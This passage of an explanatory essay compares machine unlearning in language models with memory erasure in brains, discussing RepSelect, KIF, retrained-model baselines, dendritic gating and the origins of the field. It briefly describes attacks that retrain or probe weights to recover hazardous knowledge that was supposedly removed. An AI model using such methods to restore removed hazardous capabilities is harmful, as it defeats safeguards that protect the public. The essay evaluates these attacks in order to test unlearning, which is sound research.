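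If RepSelect hides knowledge in the weaker directions, an attacker who knows this could concentrate on them. The last column of the table gives the results of this attack, which recovered less than ordinary retraining did in these tests. Such tests are still rare. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, no standard benchmark includes an adversary who can inspect the weights and adapt to the method.

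RepSelect shows that unlearning after training can be much harder to undo than many researchers thought. But resistance to relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was erased, because some of the information could still be in the weights even though these attempts didn't recover it.

### KIF and the meaning of "true erasure"

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, make a stronger claim. Their method, the Knowledge Immunization Framework (KIF), is meant to remove knowledge of a person or other subject completely. It finds a direction d in the model's activations that distinguishes prompts about the subject from random noise, then passes each activation h through a filter:

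h′ = (I + αddᵀ)h

When α = −1, its starting value, this is the same filter that blocked the France cue in the small matrix. The filter only suppresses the subject, so KIF then trains a low-rank adapter to reproduce the filtered model's refusals. The filter can then be removed.

On TOFU, KIF's forget quality was about 0.99, compared with 1.00 for a model retrained without the forgotten authors. Microsoft's study shows that such a score can guarantee little. For real subjects, including people, Mahmood and colleagues call the result "true erasure" if the subject's name appears in no more than 5% of the model's answers and has a low probability in the first steps of a response.

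Four of the nine models tested met this standard. Three others did not output the name but still gave it a high early probability, and the remaining two often named the subject. The paper concludes that standard models achieve true erasure at every size, although Llama 3B, a standard model, was among the three that still gave the name a high early probability.

Both measures depend on the model's output, and KIF's training directly penalises the subject's name. A low probability for the name therefore shows that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the model no longer stores information about the person. The adapter is another reason to doubt that the information was erased, because its weights are added to the original ones. As long as they stay separate, removing them restores the original model with all its knowledge.

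### Comparing with a model that never learned

A recovered answer might come from the model's weights, the test itself or a lucky guess. A slow recovery might mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model has become hard to train. The best way to distinguish these explanations is to give the same test to a model trained without the forgotten data.

Ebbinghaus measured memory by "savings", the share of the original learning time that is avoided when relearning. For an unlearned model, the proper baseline is the training needed by a model that never saw the material. In Shilov's Wikipedia experiment, for example, a model unlearned with RMU relearned biology in 50 steps, while a model that never saw the biology articles needed 325. The savings were 85%, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the unlearned model.

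Zero savings don't prove erasure, because some methods deliberately make a model slow to retrain. Deeb and Roger applied their test to one such method, RepNoise. After a wider search for training settings, retraining recovered as much from the protected model as from the original. An unlearned model that relearns information more slowly than a model that never had it should arouse suspicion, because losing the information wouldn't by itself explain the difference.

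Developers can retrain a network from the same starting weights on the same data without the forget set, which gives them a baseline that no brain experiment has. Wang's team compared trained flies with untrained ones, and Nabavi's team did the same with rats, but the untrained animals had different brains from the trained ones. Developers can also copy the unlearned model before each test, so that one attempt at recovery doesn't affect the next. They can repeat the tests after later edits, since those edits may make the model more likely to produce the deleted facts again.

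Retrained models differ slightly from one another by chance, so a careful comparison needs several of them. It also needs more than ordinary questions, because Gupta's unlearned models resembled the retrained one on those but revealed answers under other prompts. The strongest evidence of erasure now available is that an unlearned model reveals no more knowledge than the retrained ones under varied prompts, further training and inspection of its activations.

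Researchers can seldom compare a large commercial model with one retrained without the target knowledge, because retraining costs too much. They therefore use small models or invented facts, for which this comparison is affordable. But Deeb and Roger's results suggest that invented facts are easier to remove than knowledge from the original training, so the most rigorous comparisons may involve the knowledge that is easiest to remove.

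## Where the comparison between brains and networks holds and fails

Mice and unlearned language models can both keep knowledge that they no longer show. Much brain-inspired unlearning relies on a more hopeful comparison, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A brain holds a memory in an identifiable set of cells, and disabling those cells removes the memory.
2. An artificial network resembles a brain in the relevant respects.
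3. Therefore a network holds a piece of knowledge in an identifiable set of parts, and disabling those parts removes the knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes analogical arguments as using accepted similarities between two systems to support a further one. Such an argument can make a conclusion more likely but generally can't prove it. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* adds that two things can share many properties without sharing a particular other one. A whale and a tuna have a similar shape, fins and habitat, but the whale has no gills, because those similarities relate to swimming, not breathing. Brains and networks both have units, connections and learning, but an argument from one to the other about removing memories is sound only if they are also alike in whatever makes a memory removable.

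The claim about brains is also open to dispute. O'Sullivan doubts that anyone has clearly identified an engram. Han's mice showed no sign of their fear for 12 days after certain cells died, but in many other experiments the memory came back. The evidence from brains therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that researchers can find some of the parts that hold a piece of knowledge and stop it from appearing. A closer resemblance between brains and networks wouldn't help the case for erasure, because it would be a reason to expect networks to have something like silent engrams.

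### Sparse codes and overlapping memories

Six respects matter most for removal:

| | Brain | Standard network | Effect on removal from a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Few cells respond to each experience in some regions | Thousands of neurons may contribute to one word | Harder |
| Overlap | Depends on timing as well as similarity | Depends mainly on similarity | Side effects are common but easier to predict |
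| Redundancy | Several regions can contribute | Several layers can contribute, and people can copy the whole model | Harder |
| Learning rule | Mostly local to each synapse | One error signal adjusts all the weights | Harder to trace by activity, easier by gradients |
| Later change | Replay and consolidation continue | Weights stay fixed until someone trains them again | Easier |
| Access | Some cells, some of the time | Every weight and activation | Easier |

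A sparse code uses only a small share of the available cells for each memory. Suppose each memory uses a random 2% of them. Silencing one memory's cells then removes about 2% of the cells used by every other memory. If each memory uses 20%, the others lose about a fifth of their cells. Memories share cells even in a sparse code. With 1,000 memories at 2% each, the average cell belongs to 20 memories.

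*The case for radical optimism about interpretability* points out that widespread activity in a brain uses more energy, which favours keeping a computation concentrated. But the degree of concentration varies between regions. In Ramirez's experiment, the groups of cells representing two boxes overlapped far more in CA1 than in the dentate gyrus.

The largest Gemma 3 model needed hundreds of thousands of neurons for each token, but that figure covers everything the model does when processing the token, including grammar. Shone and Dunlap could remove most of the facts they tested by changing at most a few hundred neurons. A fact may therefore have a fairly compact trace in a network whose overall activity is dense.

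Overlap also has different causes in brains and networks. An abstract in *dendritic compartments*, a World Wide listing of neuroscience talks, mentions evidence that memories formed close together in time share neurons. Removing a mouse's memory of one event could therefore affect its memory of an unrelated event from the same afternoon. Timing matters much less in a network because developers usually shuffle its training data. Removing knowledge from a network tends to damage its knowledge of similar subjects, so a developer can test those first. For example, deleting one kind of tree from an image classifier made it worse at recognising other kinds.

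A mouse study, described in an NYU Langone Health report republished by Neuroscience News, suggests that the brain may reuse some cells for many memories without mixing them up or erasing the older ones. A recent model offers one explanation of how the brain could do this.

### Inhibition on separate dendrites

Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity* (Onasch, Miehl and colleagues, August 2026) presents a model in which learning happens on separate dendrites instead of across the whole neuron. The model addresses catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old knowledge when a network learns something new.

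In the model that SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) summarises, each excitatory neuron has several branches, and each branch responds nonlinearly to its own inputs. Inhibitory neurons signal the current context by controlling which branches can change. Learning alters only the synapses on those branches, so one neuron can join several groups of cells through different branches.

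In a preprint, Miehl (2025) described a network of 400 such neurons. Switching on one context let stable groups form on the branches released from inhibition, and these groups could complete a memory from part of its cue. In a task that combined sights and sounds, the model also distinguished images that were ambiguous on their own.

A standard artificial neuron has no branches, so it adds all its inputs into a single total. When it learns something new, any weight with an active input can change, including weights that older knowledge depends on.

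The difference also matters for deletion. Suppose one neuron must respond to two memories, A and B, whose cues are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A standard neuron adds the cues and keeps only the total, (1.6, 0.8). A branched neuron could keep each cue on a separate branch.

| | Response to cue A | Response to cue B |
|---|---|---|
| Both memories stored, either neuron | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Standard neuron after blocking cue B | 0.64 | 0 |
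| Branched neuron after clearing B's branch | 1 | 0.6 |

Clearing the branch leaves the neuron as if it had never learned B, but the neuron still responds to cue B at 0.6 because that cue resembles A. If each branch produced no output for matches below 0.7, as a nonlinear branch can, the response to B would fall to 0 and the response to A would stay at 1.

Ordinary networks can imitate part of what dendrites do, since several neurons in one layer that feed a neuron in the next behave much like dendritic branches with their own nonlinear responses. Standard training lacks the gate that controls where learning can happen. Gradient routing adds such a gate, though not one modelled on dendrites.

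*Avoiding Catastrophe* gives artificial neurons extra segments modelled on dendrites, which recognise a context and adjust the neuron's activity. Only the most active neurons then stay on, so each context uses a sparse subset of the network, though these subsets may overlap. The method was designed for learning many tasks, and deleting one would still require knowing which weights in the shared neurons belong to it.

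Some of the biology behind the Onasch model has experimental support. UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026) reports that dendrites in the mouse hippocampus appear to compute independently of the cell body. According to *The plasticity of pyramidal neurons in the behaving brain*, researchers have also observed changes confined to parts of dendrites in several brain regions in living animals. But The Transmitter's news report *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) reported in October that experiments had yet to confirm the mechanism itself.

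If the model is right, most engram experiments work at too coarse a scale. Killing a labelled cell would destroy every memory on its branches. Hayashi-Takagi's method of shrinking particular spines would come closer to removing one memory and sparing the rest.

### Redundancy, learning rules and access

Backup copies make knowledge harder to remove from both brains and networks. Suppose a fact has several independent copies, any of which is enough to produce the answer, and a search finds each copy 90% of the time. With three copies, the search finds them all 73% of the time, and with five, only 59%. Unlike brains, networks can also be copied whole. Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people may hold complete copies, and editing one file doesn't change the others.

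Learning in a brain depends mostly on what is happening near each synapse, together with signals such as dopamine that reach many cells. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) describes a mechanism that works over longer timescales, in addition to the familiar one in which neurons that fire together wire together. Still, the location of a change is closely related to which cells were active, and a mouse can learn to fear a box in a few minutes, so it makes sense to label active cells during a short window.

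Gradient descent works differently, because the change in one weight depends on the state of the whole network. A language model may also meet the same fact in many documents over a long training run, so there may be no single moment at which to label anything. Dai's team found that high activity on a fact did not reliably indicate which neurons mattered. Gradients partly make up for this by estimating how much each weight affects a chosen answer, information that no brain experiment gives for every synapse.

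After learning, a brain keeps reworking what it has stored. In the NYU study, the shared CA1 cells stayed highly active during sleep and replayed patterns from waking life. A memory may come to depend on other cells within weeks, so silencing the original cells may no longer suppress it. The knowledge stored in today's AI systems, by contrast, is fixed once training ends, as an essay in the magazine Asterisk explains. A piece of knowledge stays in the same place even if a developer takes months to find it, and a successful deletion lasts until someone trains or edits the model again.

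Access is the greatest advantage developers have over neuroscientists. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network on as many inputs as they like. According to notes on the same essay, they also know the strength of every connection, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show.

Jonas and Kording's experiments on a microprocessor showed that complete access to a system is not enough to understand it. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues that neuroscientists learned this about brains, where looking at single neurons often wasn't enough, so they also studied behaviour, wiring and patterns across populations of cells. Access also helps attackers, because anyone who downloads a model can use the developer's own removal tools to search for knowledge that remains.

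Networks are easier than brains to search, edit and test, but their knowledge is not necessarily easier to separate. The argument from analogy depends on separable knowledge, which is where the resemblance between brains and networks is weakest or least certain. Better access can partly compensate for this. RepSelect, for example, used a detailed analysis of activations to make hazardous knowledge hard to relearn. But that success relied on access that researchers don't have to brains, so it is poor support for the analogy.

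### Names, hypotheses and tests

An analogy can suggest an idea without justifying it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats suggesting and justifying as related but different roles. Unlearning researchers have taken names, hypotheses and tests from neuroscience, and each has to be justified in a different way.

Selective synaptic dampening has a name borrowed from neuroscience. Calling it "selective weight dampening" would leave every formula and result the same, but the name would be less memorable, and perhaps fewer readers would think the method has biological support.

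Reverse learning is an example of a hypothesis that contributed more to neuroscience than to computing. Hopfield's group reached the idea without thinking about dreams, so the algorithm would have existed without Crick and Mitchison's theory. But the theory gave researchers a reason to look for something similar in sleeping animals.

Tests are harder to replace. The experiment that blocked CREB in mice compared cells active during fear learning with cells active in a harmless place. The two groups differed mainly in what the mouse was doing when the researchers labelled the cells.

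The same design would work for AI Engram. A researcher could remove the "cat" trace from one copy of a classifier and the "lorry" trace from another, scale both edits to the same size, and test both copies on cats. If the lorry edit harmed cat recognition as much as the cat edit did, the cat edit's effect would be due to general damage. Standard forgetting and retention scores can show that an edit did damage elsewhere, but not what an equally large edit aimed at something else would have done.

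Machine learning researchers could have designed this control without neuroscience, since matched comparisons are common throughout experimental science. But neuroscientists have spent decades studying systems they could only partly observe, and have discovered many ways to misinterpret their results. Without their work, unlearning researchers would probably have repeated more of those mistakes.

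### Did machine unlearning come from the brain?

Ren and Xia (2024) state in their review, *Brain-inspired Artificial Intelligence*, that the brain's selective forgetting and rewiring, which they call synaptic pruning, inspired the theoretical foundation of machine unlearning. The only evidence they cite is a survey, *Machine Unlearning: A Comprehensive Survey* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024). The survey's introduction instead traces machine unlearning to laws that let people demand the deletion of their data. It also mentions outdated data and security as motives, but not the brain.

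*Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015), which named the field, gives similar reasons. Cao and Yang wanted to let users withdraw private data, let operators remove data planted by attackers, and correct errors. For example, one member of their laboratory kept receiving news about a television show because a friend had searched for it on his laptop, and the news continued even after he deleted the search.

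Cao and Yang rewrote learning algorithms so that the model depends on a few stored sums. For example, a system that stores the total and count of a million ratings can remove one rating from their average by subtracting it from the total and reducing the count by one. With this approach, a malware detector that took more than a day to retrain could remove an example in less than a second. Bhattacharjee's team later used stored sums to delete records from image classifiers.

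Cao and Yang say they were inspired by earlier work that used such sums to spread machine learning over many processors. None of their 80 references is about the brain. They don't cite the 1983 paper by Hopfield's group, although it had "unlearning" in its title.

Pruning is also a poor description of the problem. In Ren and Xia's account, the brain prunes less useful or redundant information to stay efficient. Deletion requests don't depend on how useful a record is, so a company may have to remove data that improves its model. Pruning did inspire particular methods, such as the one for spiking networks, and Ren and Xia's claim would be reasonable if it were limited to those, but it is wrong about the field as a whole.

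### Should researchers keep borrowing?

The best argument for borrowing from brains is that they keep learning for decades while storing new memories among old ones, which networks do badly. The essay in Asterisk gives a precedent from elsewhere in AI. DeepMind's system for playing Atari games, which became famous in 2013, drew partly on the way the hippocampus replays experience and on research into dopamine and reward. The essay also argues that AI researchers still have much to learn from the signals that guide what a brain learns.

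This argument will become stronger if AI models start to learn continually. Later learning could then bring back something a developer had deleted, and methods that assume fixed weights would work less well. Dendritic gating would become more relevant. Even O'Sullivan, a critic of engram research, includes the difference between erasure and inaccessibility among the field's lessons for AI.

However, the AI researcher Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods with a lot of data and computation tend to beat hand-crafted designs, including those inspired by the brain. He called this the "bitter lesson". The transformer, as Asterisk notes, owes little to the brain. Unlearning fits this pattern fairly well. AI Engram's formula can also be derived from natural gradient descent, and three iterative methods with no biological basis scored better overall than AI Engram on TOFU. Gradient routing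 and RepSelect also came from engineering. Unlearning is judged against a model retrained without the forgotten data, which has no equivalent in an animal.

Natural selection could favour forgetting that helped an animal behave well, and making a memory inaccessible may often have been enough for that. Animals have never had to prove that a particular memory was deleted, or prevent an expert with full access to their brains from recovering it. A method that copied the brain faithfully might therefore suppress knowledge very well without erasing it.

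The engineering case is currently stronger for algorithms that work on models that are already trained. The question is more open for networks that learn continually. Researchers could settle part of it by training two networks of the same size on the same labelled data, one with dendritic gating and the other with gradient routing, then deleting one subject from each. If the dendritic version kept more of its other knowledge and relearned the deleted subject no faster, biology would have contributed something that engineering had not.
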